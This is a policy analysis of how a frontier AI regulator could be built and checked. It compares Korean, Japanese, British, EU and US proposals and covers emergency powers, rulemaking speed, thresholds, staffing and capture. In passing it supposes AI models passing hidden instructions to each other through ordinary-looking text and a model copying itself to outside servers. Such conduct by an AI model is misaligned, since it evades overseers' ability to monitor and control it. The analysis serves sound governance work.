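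South Korea's safety duties would probably apply, because the model is well above the compute threshold and an attack on a hospital or power grid could affect many people's lives. The company might argue that its model wasn't state-of-the-art if rivals had already released better ones. If the duties applied, the company would have to assess the risk, reduce it and send the results to the ministry. The act leaves the details of submission to a ministry notice, so the act itself doesn't guarantee that the ministry would receive the results before the release.

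If the ministry thought the safeguards were inadequate, it could investigate and order the company to correct them. It is unclear whether the ministry could also order the company to postpone the release. Its power to suspend a violation might allow this, since releasing a model without adequate safeguards could itself be the violation. But the company could argue that the act requires it to manage risks and doesn't prohibit any model.

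It might not bother to argue. The company spends

$5 billion ÷ 525,600 minutes ≈ $9,500 a minute,

so the maximum fine of about $20,000 equals roughly two minutes of its spending. Even if the ministry could issue a new order and a new fine every week for a year, the total would be about $1 million, or less than two hours' spending. The company would have better reasons to obey, such as its reputation and its Korean customers. During the grace period the ministry probably wouldn't start an investigation at all, because nobody has died and no one's rights have been abused.

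In Japan the government could ask the company about the model and advise it to delay the release, but could not force it to. Officials could coordinate quickly, since every minister belongs to the headquarters, and they could warn hospitals and power companies to expect attacks.

The effect of these laws depends as much on where the company is located as on their wording. An American order would bind the company that holds the model. If South Korea alone kept the model off the Korean market, a criminal in another country could still use it to attack Korean computers.

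### Broad discretion and strong powers

A regulator's power depends on how much the legislature lets it decide and on what it can make a company do, but people who call a proposed regulator "powerful" often don't separate the two. South Korea's ministry decides a great deal. It set the compute threshold, added two conditions and determined whom much of the act protects. But it can do little to a company that refuses to follow an order.

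By contrast, the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill combines narrow rulemaking powers with strong enforcement powers. Congress would keep control of the compute threshold, but the Energy Department could demand a model's weights and fine a company that withheld them at least $1 million a day. The EU's AI Office has the same combination.

Suppose researchers discovered that models could pass hidden instructions to each other through ordinary-looking text. South Korea's ministry could revise a notice to tell developers how to assess that risk, because South Korean law already requires them to identify risks. But the ministry could do little if a developer refused. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that used such messages to prepare an imminent catastrophic attack, but the under secretary would have no explicit power to add hidden messages to the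 list of incidents that companies must report.

A legislature can therefore strengthen a regulator without giving it more discretion. South Korea's National Assembly could raise the maximum fine and apply it directly to breaches of the safety duties without changing the ministry's rulemaking power. Japan would also have to add a specific safety duty, because its act contains none for a fine to enforce.

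## Where should the regulator sit, and who would check it?

A testing institute such as AISI could become the regulator, or it could keep testing models while a separate body enforced the rules. The regulator could also be either an office under a minister or a commission whose members vote. In the United States, a commission now offers less protection from political pressure, because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can dismiss members of commissions that make and enforce rules. Protection would have to come mainly from limits in the regulator's statute and from judges who apply them.

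### Should the body that tests models also regulate them?

The campaign group ControlAI wants AISI to do both. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, its brief for British politicians, proposes that AISI issue three kinds of license. Developers would need a license to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, data centers to run more than 10^17 operations a second, and businesses to build applications on a licensed model. A new board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown.

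The practical case for this plan is that AISI already has expert staff and working relationships with the main developers. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent, and a separate regulator would have to compete with AISI to hire them. A single body could also act faster. If its testers found that a model's safeguards had failed, they could help write a corrective order that week and defend it on appeal, whereas a separate regulator might want to repeat the tests first.

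But licensing would change AISI's work a great deal. If a modern AI chip does about 10^15 operations a second, the data center license would apply to any site with more than

10^17 ÷ 10^15 = 100 chips.

A hundred chips running at full speed would need more than three years (10^8 seconds) to train one model at ControlAI's own threshold. AISI's experts could end up processing applications from many small data centers that pose little danger on their own. Parliament could avoid this by choosing a higher number.

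The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with academics, instead recommended a statute that would make AISI independent of ministers but leave it without regulatory powers. It argued that becoming a regulator would undermine AISI's position as a trusted technical body. For example, an engineer who notices odd behavior in an unreleased model might mention it to an AISI scientist who could help explain it, but the company's lawyers might forbid the same conversation with an inspector who could fine the company. The paper cited a British precedent in health data, where the National Data Guardian gives guidance and the Information Commissioner's Office has the enforcement powers.

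Staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper, though contributors did not necessarily agree with all of it. These companies would benefit from a tester that had no power to punish them, but their staff are also in a good position to know how developers would react to a tester with that power.

The paper's own plan makes separation less useful than it sounds. AISI would monitor developers' compliance with the rules and publish its findings, and until a regulator took over, ministers could use its evidence to impose penalties. A company that admitted a breach to AISI could therefore still be fined. To keep developers candid, Parliament would have to limit what AISI could pass on, but then the regulator might not hear about a dangerous model.

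American aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers. It removes names before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use them to punish anyone. The regulator still uses its own powers to inspect aircraft and investigate violations. An AI law could likewise protect information that developers volunteer to AISI, while a regulator separately required certain tests and incident reports.

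The Commons business committee also wants a regulator separate from AISI. Separation would also help when testing misses a problem, because the body that tested the model might be slow to admit that it had missed something, and an outside regulator would have less to lose by asking whether it had.

Comparing Britain with the EU could help settle whether one body should both test models and punish developers, since AISI and the EU's AI Office deal with many of the same companies but only the AI Office can punish them. Researchers could check how long before release each body sees a model, whether developers switch off safeguards for its tests, and how often they volunteer problems. If developers told AISI much more, that would support keeping the roles apart, but if they told both about the same amount, Britain would gain little from paying for two bodies.

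There isn't much evidence yet on how developers respond to enforcers. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents to the AI Office about their 2026 incidents, though not enough to satisfy it. September's interruption to AISI's access doesn't help answer the question, because it came at the White House's request. For now, keeping AISI separate from the regulator looks like the safer choice for Britain. Parliament could merge the two later, but AISI might find it hard to win back developers' trust after a few years of fining them. The argument is weaker in the United States, where CAISI is small and has less of a relationship with developers to lose.

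### Khanna's commission

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic turned both off for every customer in response, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*.

The administration had security reasons for the order. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* explained that Mythos can find software flaws that attackers could exploit. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, wrote that the government had also been warned that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon contract, and some suspected the order was a punishment. Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan,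 called it "the antithesis of the rule of law", The National (2026) reported. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

Ball also thought the policy was inconsistent. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he pointed out that the administration was loosening limits on chip sales to China while cutting off allied governments, many of which used Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems.

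Outsiders had no good way to tell whether the order was a reasonable precaution or revenge. Later that month Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an independent body like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, or the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity and gas. The proposal reflects a worry that officials who answer to the president could use safety powers for political ends.

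Both of Khanna's models are five-member commissions. The president nominates the members, the Senate confirms them, and they serve staggered five-year terms. No more than three can belong to one party. If such a commission had considered the June order, at least three members would normally have had to agree to it, and dissenters could have published their objections.

*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) made a similar proposal in September. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, prefers five members to a single head because they would deliberate more and bring more perspectives. He would let the commission make rules, gather facts, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders, but he is unsure whether it should license developers or take its funding from AI companies. ControlAI's American brief, also titled *A New Regulator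 for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes a bipartisan commission outside the Commerce Department. The group concedes that moving the work out of Commerce has drawbacks. It advises against the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with AI companies.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would keep the work in the Commerce Department, which already houses the government's model testers and runs export controls. One secretary can also decide faster than five commissioners who have to meet and vote. But the department exists partly to promote American business, and it issued the order that prompted Khanna's proposal. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also allow the secretary to issue an emergency order even if the under secretary for AI security thought it was groundless.

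### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. A statute let presidents remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Slaughter sued after Trump told them their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities, without accusing them of any of these.

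On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the FTC's removal protections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the officials who exercise it. The FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases and sues in federal court.

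A frontier AI commission would do most of the same things. Congress could give its members fixed terms, but the president could dismiss any of them at any time. The Court left open whether the Federal Reserve is different. Sunstein thinks it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress could make an AI commission independent. The Court's reasoning also seems to apply to both of Khanna's models. Trump had already fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in June 2025.

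A commission would still have some value. Congress could require its members to vote and give reasons, and a president who wanted a different result might have to fire members publicly to get it. The Senate would have to confirm their replacements. But a president can fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty, and Trump's dismissals left the FTC with only Republicans. Sunstein suggests a president could publicly promise to dismiss AI commissioners only for good cause. No court could enforce the promise, but breaking it would be embarrassing.

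The ruling gives Americans a new reason to separate testing from enforcement. The Court accepted that its rule need not apply to an agency that exercises "no part of the executive power", citing *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 case about the Federal Election Commission. Congress had appointed some of that commission's members itself, and the justices held that a commission chosen this way could investigate and publish information, but not make rules or enforce the law. Congress might therefore be able to protect the head of an institute that only tested models and published the results.

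No court has decided this for an AI institute. The protection might also fail if the institute could compel developers to hand over models, because the Court counted the FTC's investigations of businesses as executive work. Even so, an institute that the president couldn't control would be useful. If the commerce secretary called a model an imminent danger but the institute had published test results indicating otherwise, the developer could show those results to a judge.

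Britain has no equivalent rule, so Parliament could limit the grounds on which ministers may dismiss a regulator's board. Ministers could still apply pressure. In January 2025 they pushed out the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, an independent regulator, because they wanted it to do more for economic growth.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic is the clearest recent example of a government using wide discretion against an AI developer. In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, which it thought Claude couldn't yet carry out reliably.

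On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused again. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The department made its designations under two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts.

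Anthropic won in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, punished it without giving it a chance to respond, and exceeded the statute. The government's only justification was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude once the military had installed it. The government later backed away from that claim, and also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin noted that the department had threatened to compel Anthropic to work for it days before calling the company a threat, and had kept negotiating with the company afterwards.

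In Washington, DC, Anthropic lost its challenge to the designation under the other statute. An appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, according to MeriTalk. At a hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas was more sympathetic to the department, on the grounds that the AI it would need in three months would be totally different from the AI it was using. The court upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability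 to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The two judgments can coexist because they apply different statutes, but together they show how unpredictable a vague power can be. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that in April the appeals judges had called the question of what counts as a supply-chain risk "novel and difficult". The case was also slow. Lin's judgment came 181 days after Trump's order, while the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary stop a model for 135 days before having to renew the stop order.

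The case is weaker evidence about how a frontier regulator would behave. The dispute began because the department, as a customer, didn't like a supplier's terms, and Lin agreed that it could buy its AI from someone else. Nobody was deciding whether Claude was safe for the public. A regulator limited by statute to catastrophic risks would have found it harder to justify punishing a company for its views on surveillance.

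The case also doesn't show that companies are safer without a regulator. Officials already had broad powers over purchasing and exports, and they would keep them if Congress did nothing. But the FRONTIER Act's clause against citing imminent catastrophic risk outside the emergency process wouldn't have helped Anthropic in February, because the Pentagon's stated concern was sabotage. A regulator would also give a vindictive administration a stronger power to use against companies. Anthropic lost customers because of the designation, whereas an emergency order could stop the company from using its own model.

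### Checks on emergency powers

A narrow trigger would give judges a standard for reviewing an order. Bureau of AI criticizes the SAFE AI Act's outline, as it does California's proposals, for not explaining what evidence would prove a "serious and immediate danger". Congress could instead list events, such as a model copying itself to outside servers or a hostile government stealing its weights, but the list would miss dangers nobody had thought of. One compromise would be to cover those cases with a general power that expired after, say, 10 days unless a court extended it.

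The FRONTIER Act has time limits, and the secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. But court review would have to wait for a final order, so if the secretary let a provisional order lapse and never issued a final one, it seems that no court could ever review it. A developer that asked for a hearing on the first day might have to wait 30 days for a decision and another 7 for the order to lapse. For a model that earns $4 billion a year, that would cost

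$4 billion × 37 ÷ 365 ≈ $405 million.

A secretary who wanted to spoil a company's launch could therefore do so without convincing a judge. The bill's exception for constitutional claims covers only claims that the emergency section, or the secretary's authority under the act, is unconstitutional. A company that complained, as Anthropic did, that officials were punishing it for what it had said might not qualify. Congress could fix this by letting developers take claims of retaliation to court immediately.

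Written reasons are probably the easiest check to impose, and Lin's judgment shows how useful they can be, because she could compare the Pentagon's memo with what officials had said and done at the time. Under the FRONTIER Act, every order would have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order. The secretary would also have to publish final orders (but not provisional ones), with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and national security. A final order would need a technical assessment only if the secretary had already published methods for making one. A secretary could therefore avoid assessments by never publishing methods, so the bill should require the secretary to publish them.

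A developer would first appeal inside the department. The secretary could choose the hearing officer, but would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supported it. After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The order would normally stay in force during the case, and the judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Judges tend to defer to the government on national security, as the appeals court did in April, so a developer with a good case could still lose.

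Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days and a report on the use of the power at least every six months. It couldn't cancel an order by a simple vote. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has had to pass a law to reverse an executive action, and the president can veto that law. Congress could avoid the veto by making long orders expire unless it passed a law to extend them, but a filibuster could then block the extension and put a dangerous model back in use.

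A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, would apply the same idea to the regulator. The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill has one, but the summary of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists none. An expiry date would make Congress review how officials had used their powers, but an unrelated political fight could also end the regulator, perhaps just as models became more dangerous. If Congress does include a sunset, it should end any preemption of state law on the same day. Otherwise the federal rules could lapse while states were still barred from replacing them.

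## Could it write sound rules fast enough?

A regulator probably couldn't write sound rules fast enough through ordinary rulemaking alone. Major US rules usually take more than two years, while the length of the software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every few months. The regulator could keep up better if the legislature put lasting duties in the statute and let officials apply them to each developer. That would take expert staff, and US judges would still ask whether the officials had the authority and evidence for their decisions.

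### How long rules take

The consumer group Public Citizen measured how long US agencies spent on "economically significant" rules, broadly those with effects of at least $100 million a year. It counted from a rule's first appearance in the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of planned regulations. Its *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) gives an average of 2.4 years, based on more than two decades of data. Rules finished in 2015 averaged 3.4 years, according to its *Unsafe Delays* (2016), and the workplace safety agency averaged 12 years. The Environmental Protection Agency took almost four years, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016).

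Public Citizen left out rules that agencies had finished before listing them in the agenda. American Action Forum, a think tank critical of regulation, counted at least 22 of these since 2005 and objected that leaving them out raised the average. The criticism is fair because a frontier regulator would want to know how fast an agency can move when it has to. Other studies measure from an earlier point and get longer times. Researchers found a median of 7.3 years for the Food and Drug Administration's most important rules of 2000 to 2012, including work before the formal proposal, according to Medical Xpress (2014).

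The required steps set a rough minimum. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, explain that a White House office reviews a significant rule before the agency proposes it and again before the agency makes it final. Each review can last 90 days and typically takes about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*. A major rule then normally has to wait 60 days before it takes effect. With a 60-day comment period, that comes to

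75 + 60 + 75 + 60 = 270 days,

without any time to gather evidence, write the rule or answer the comments. A year would therefore be quick. The FRONTIER Act would allow only 180 days for its main rules, but the two reviews and the comment period alone would take 210. The under secretary would need faster reviews, a shorter comment period or both.

The Paperwork Reduction Act could add to the delay. An agency needs White House approval before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies. Regulations presume that questions sent to most of an industry meet that test, even if the industry has only six companies. Mark and Scher say approval can take up to 208 days, but their total leaves out the final 60-day review, which brings the steps they list to 268 days.

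Britain's parliamentary stage is much shorter. Ministers normally leave at least 21 days between presenting an instrument under the negative procedure and bringing it into force. But most of the work comes earlier, in consultation and drafting. Ofcom, the communications regulator, took almost 17 months from the passage of the Online Safety Act in October 2023 to bring its first codes on illegal content into force. This is only one case, and the codes were not statutory instruments, but an AI regulator starting from a new act would face a similar job. Ministers can act very fast in an emergency. In March 2020 they made lockdown regulations that took effect the same day, and Parliament voted on them afterwards.

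### How fast models change

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled programmer four hours, its time horizon is four hours, even if the model finishes in ten minutes.

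In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend held, they would grow during a 12-month rulemaking by a factor of

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10,

and during a 24-month rulemaking by a factor of

2^(24/3.6) ≈ 100.

The best public models had reached about 27 hours. Ten times that is 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and a hundred times is 2,700 hours, or well over a year.

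Both figures matter even for an agency that always finishes a rule in 12 months. Suppose it collects its evidence in January 2027, and the rule takes effect in January 2028. If it starts on a replacement that same day, the replacement takes effect in January 2029. The evidence behind the first rule is therefore one year old when the rule takes effect and two years old when it is replaced.

The calculation is sensitive to the doubling time. At METR's earlier estimate of seven months, for 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026), horizons would grow about 3.3 times in a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A 10% error would put the one-year figure between 8 and 13. The horizons were much less certain and could be off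 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, partly because few people have completed the longest tasks. In its January 2026 dataset, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

A horizon ten times as long also doesn't make a model ten times as capable or dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. METR's trend comes from tasks with checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

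The gap may be even wider in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's records of how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated.

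These are good reasons not to treat the hundredfold figure as a forecast for office work. They apply less to hacking, because an attacker can easily check whether a break-in worked.

The trend also affects some rules far more than others. A duty to report a stolen model within 72 hours works just as well when models improve. But a rule might instead require developers to run a fixed set of hacking tasks, the hardest of which takes an expert 100 hours. If models started with a 27-hour horizon and improved at METR's rate, they would complete half of the hardest tasks after about seven months. The test would then no longer distinguish well between strong models, and the agency might still be reviewing public comments on the rule.

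### Why fixed thresholds go stale

Compute thresholds also become outdated, partly because algorithms improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. Suppose a model needs 10^26 operations today to become good enough at biology to worry a regulator. At that rate, a developer could reach the same level two years later with

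10^26 ÷ 2^(24/8) = 1.25 × 10^25 operations,

an eighth of the American threshold. A few months after that, the model would fall below the EU's threshold too.

Companies keep buying more chips, and the largest training runs have grown roughly fourfold a year, so a compute threshold that covers only the leaders now will eventually cover companies far behind them. If the largest run today uses 5 × 10^26 operations, a company working at a hundredth of that scale uses 5 × 10^24. If its runs also grow fourfold a year, they will cross a threshold of 10^26 in a little over two years, though the company may be no closer to the frontier.

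A fixed threshold can miss a dangerous model while covering a harmless one. Raising it helps the harmless model's developer but still misses the dangerous model, and lowering it covers more companies that pose little risk. A regulator would need to be able to raise or lower the threshold and to add or exempt individual models.

### Ways to go faster

An interim final rule takes effect before the agency receives public comments on it. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), US agencies published 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, including 128 that they issued without first proposing them. Of those 128, 116 were interim rules, and agencies cited "good cause" for 82 of them. Agencies used the procedure heavily during the pandemic, but otherwise issued only 2 to 10 such major rules a year.

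Courts are reluctant to accept good cause as a reason for skipping public comment. In 2004 an appeals court let aviation agencies skip comments on a rule for revoking the certificates of pilots who posed a security risk, even though the agencies issued the rule more than a year after the September 11 attacks. But a district court blocked the pandemic mask mandate on public transport partly because health officials had improperly skipped comments. An AI regulator would have a strong case for skipping them just after discovering a new kind of attack, but a weak one for an annual update it could have foreseen.

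Congress can remove this doubt by authorizing a faster procedure. The Energy Department, for instance, can issue some appliance efficiency standards directly when manufacturers, states and consumer groups propose them jointly, and withdraw them if it receives serious objections. A similar procedure for AI could work well for rules on matters such as encrypting model weights, on which developers and safety groups might agree. It would help little with a rule that one large developer was determined to block.

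Adjustable thresholds solve a narrower problem. For example, Congress could let the regulator set the compute threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, with a 30-day comment period and a review every six months. This would give American officials some of the freedom South Korea's ministry has to change its threshold by decree. The limits would keep the regulator from extending the law to ordinary businesses.

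Guidance is faster, because US agencies don't have to seek comments on general statements of policy. A regulator could publish a list of hacking tests each month and promise that any developer that ran them would satisfy its statutory duty to assess the risk. Developers could still use other tests if they could show them to be at least as good. But if officials punished companies simply for ignoring the list, a court could treat it as a binding rule and strike it down because the regulator had skipped the required procedure.

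The regulator could also incorporate a technical standard by reference. Instead of writing hundreds of pages itself, it would write a short rule requiring companies to follow a standard from NIST or an industry body. In the United States, though, the rule covers only the edition it names. If a better edition comes out, companies can keep using the old one until the regulator amends its rule, so the method saves more work than time. It also gives influence to whoever writes the standard, and AI developers have the most experts to send to the meetings where standards are written.

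Company-specific supervision suits frontier AI best because so few companies develop it. Bank examiners already work this way, studying one bank's records, discussing problems with its managers and requiring changes without writing a new rule for all banks. If an AI supervisor found that a developer's test computers could reach the internet, the supervisor could order that company to disconnect them. This would not require notice and comment, which applies to rules but not to an order against one company after an investigation.

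Supervisors may treat similar companies differently, and outsiders may never find out. An administration that disliked a developer could also disguise punishment as technical demands. Written reasons for orders, quick appeals and published summaries would help. Once supervisors were giving every company the same order, the agency could turn it into a general rule based on that experience.

### What US courts could undo

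A court can set aside a rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that didn't fit the evidence. A regulator that required a particular deception test would have to show why it chose that test, and a developer could respond with research that appeared while the agency was writing the rule. Since *Loper Bright* in 2024, judges have also decided for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to hold that the power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" did not let the EPA push power companies from coal to other sources. Revesz (2025) notes in *New Challenges for Federal Regulations*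 that some people saw both decisions as "ringing blows" to federal rulemaking. Mark and Scher have no doubt that the major questions doctrine would apply to the licensing of AI models.

Licensing also raises free-speech objections. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which only a machine can use. They also expect it to protect the text that people produce with a model. The Supreme Court has not ruled on these questions. If the protection applies, a license would be a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before publication. Courts allow some such licensing if the law sets clear standards, requires a prompt decision, allows an appeal to a judge and makes the government justify a refusal. The 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework did not include grounds for refusal, a deadline or an appeal,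 so a law copied from it would have been easy to challenge in court.

Much would then depend on what the license tested. Judges are more lenient toward rules on how a product works than toward rules that single out certain content, and a test for bioweapon instructions could count as either. Even under the stricter standard, the government could cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution. The Court did not require proof of an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think the argument would work better for biological weapons than for loss of control, which some judges might find too speculative. They wrote in September 2025, before the break-ins of summer 2026 gave the government more evidence.

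Careful drafting can fix much of this. Congress could explicitly authorize the regulator to prohibit the training, internal use or release of a model that poses listed dangers, which would largely answer the objections based on *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine. It could also write the four licensing safeguards into the statute, send challenges to one court with deadlines for hearing them, and exempt urgent rules from White House review and the Paperwork Reduction Act.

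Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from the Administrative Procedure Act as well, but this may go too far. Public comments help an agency that knows less than the companies find its mistakes, and they put its reasoning on record for a judge to examine. A short comment period, or comments after an interim rule, would keep most of that benefit. Congress also can't exempt a law from the First Amendment, and clear wording can't make up for weak evidence. If a judge suspends a rule during a lawsuit, it may have no effect for months, even if the regulator eventually wins.

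### Staff and money

Even with faster procedures, a regulator would need expert staff, and AISI has been unusually good at recruiting them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. Its 2025 job advertisements offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, while leading developers often pay several times as much. Early access to unreleased models and a public mission evidently offset some of the pay gap. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching these staff. Writing rules, defending them in court and answering companies' lawyers would all take time away from testing.

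Metreweli, the head of MI6, compared AISI's funding of £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, according to Business Quarter. (AISI itself reports £66 million.) On Metreweli's figures, AISI gets

£80 million ÷ £2 trillion = 0.004%,

or £1 for every £25,000 that the world spends on AI. The comparison is striking but doesn't tell Parliament how much a regulator needs. Much of the £2 trillion pays for chips and data centers, and inspecting a model costs far less than building one. Pay is a more useful place to look. Giving 100 technical staff another £100,000 each would cost £10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's budget on Metreweli's figure. If AISI starts losing people to developers, the government could afford to compete for many of them, provided it was willing to pay them more than most senior civil servants.

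CAISI's position is much worse. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overhead, its $10 million would pay for

$10 million ÷ $250,000 = 40 people,

with nothing left for computing. Most federal salaries also stop just short of $200,000.

Close supervision would cost more than CAISI now has, though not much by the industry's standards. Ten specialists for each of six developers, at $500,000 a person including computing, would come to

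6 × 10 × $500,000 = $30 million a year.

Congress could charge this cost to the developers, as New York plans to do for its own office. Hiring 60 such people would be harder than paying for them, because the companies they would supervise are trying to hire them too.

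## Would it protect large companies or hold up the technology?

A frontier AI regulator could both protect large companies and hold up the technology, depending on its rules. The best evidence comes from American drug regulation. By one careful estimate, a stricter approval law roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug, and it probably favored large firms. In studies of nuclear power, regulation accounts for only part of the rise in costs. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes illustrate a different danger, that a regulator will trust a large company too much. Among AI developers, those that publish their models' weights probably have the most to lose from licensing.

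### Fixed costs and friendly rules

Critics say that licensing would shield large developers from competition, partly because it would add costs that don't depend much on a company's size. Suppose every developer had to spend $20 million a year on safety staff, outside tests and lawyers. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend

$20 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.04%

of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%.

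But a start-up of that size is unlikely to be training a frontier model. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI development, the same $20 million would add 2%, so the cost of chips would keep out far more rivals than the cost of compliance. Waiting for a license could hurt a new company more than paying for compliance. If a license took six months, an established developer could rely on sales of its older models while it waited, but a new one might run out of money.

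Large developers could also shape the requirements. A regulator would need their technical knowledge and would hire some of their former staff. It might come to see their way of working as the only safe one, which is a common form of regulatory capture. For example, a rule requiring every developer to have 200 security engineers would change nothing at the largest companies, but it would shut out a smaller company that had found a better way to protect its model weights.

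The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned in 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, according to the technology-law society SCL. The committee feared that a few firms could quickly gain control of a critical market. It thought warnings of human extinction were exaggerated, but still called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. Evidently it saw capture as a reason to promote competition and transparency rather than to leave developers alone.

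Altman's support for licensing in 2023 fits the critics' theory, but the developers' more recent lobbying doesn't fit it well. By 2025 Altman was asking for regulation that wouldn't slow OpenAI down, and Hashim considers the draft bill Anthropic circulated in 2026 much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) observes that the main developers have generally not objected to letting the government evaluate their models. If these companies wanted a license to keep rivals out, they would presumably be asking for one. For now they seem more likely to use their influence to weaken the rules, though that could change if licensing began to look inevitable.

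### Developers who publish their weights

A rule can treat large and small companies alike and still exclude open-weight developers. Suppose a law requires every developer to watch for misuse, repair faulty safeguards after release and withdraw a model when ordered to. A company can do all of this if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has published the weights, because anyone may be running a copy. Even without mentioning them, the law would in effect ban open-weight frontier models.

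Losing open-weight models would remove an important source of competition. They are only months behind the best closed models on AISI's cyber tasks, so a customer who dislikes a closed developer's prices or terms may have a fairly good alternative. Small firms can also build products on a published model without asking its developer for permission.

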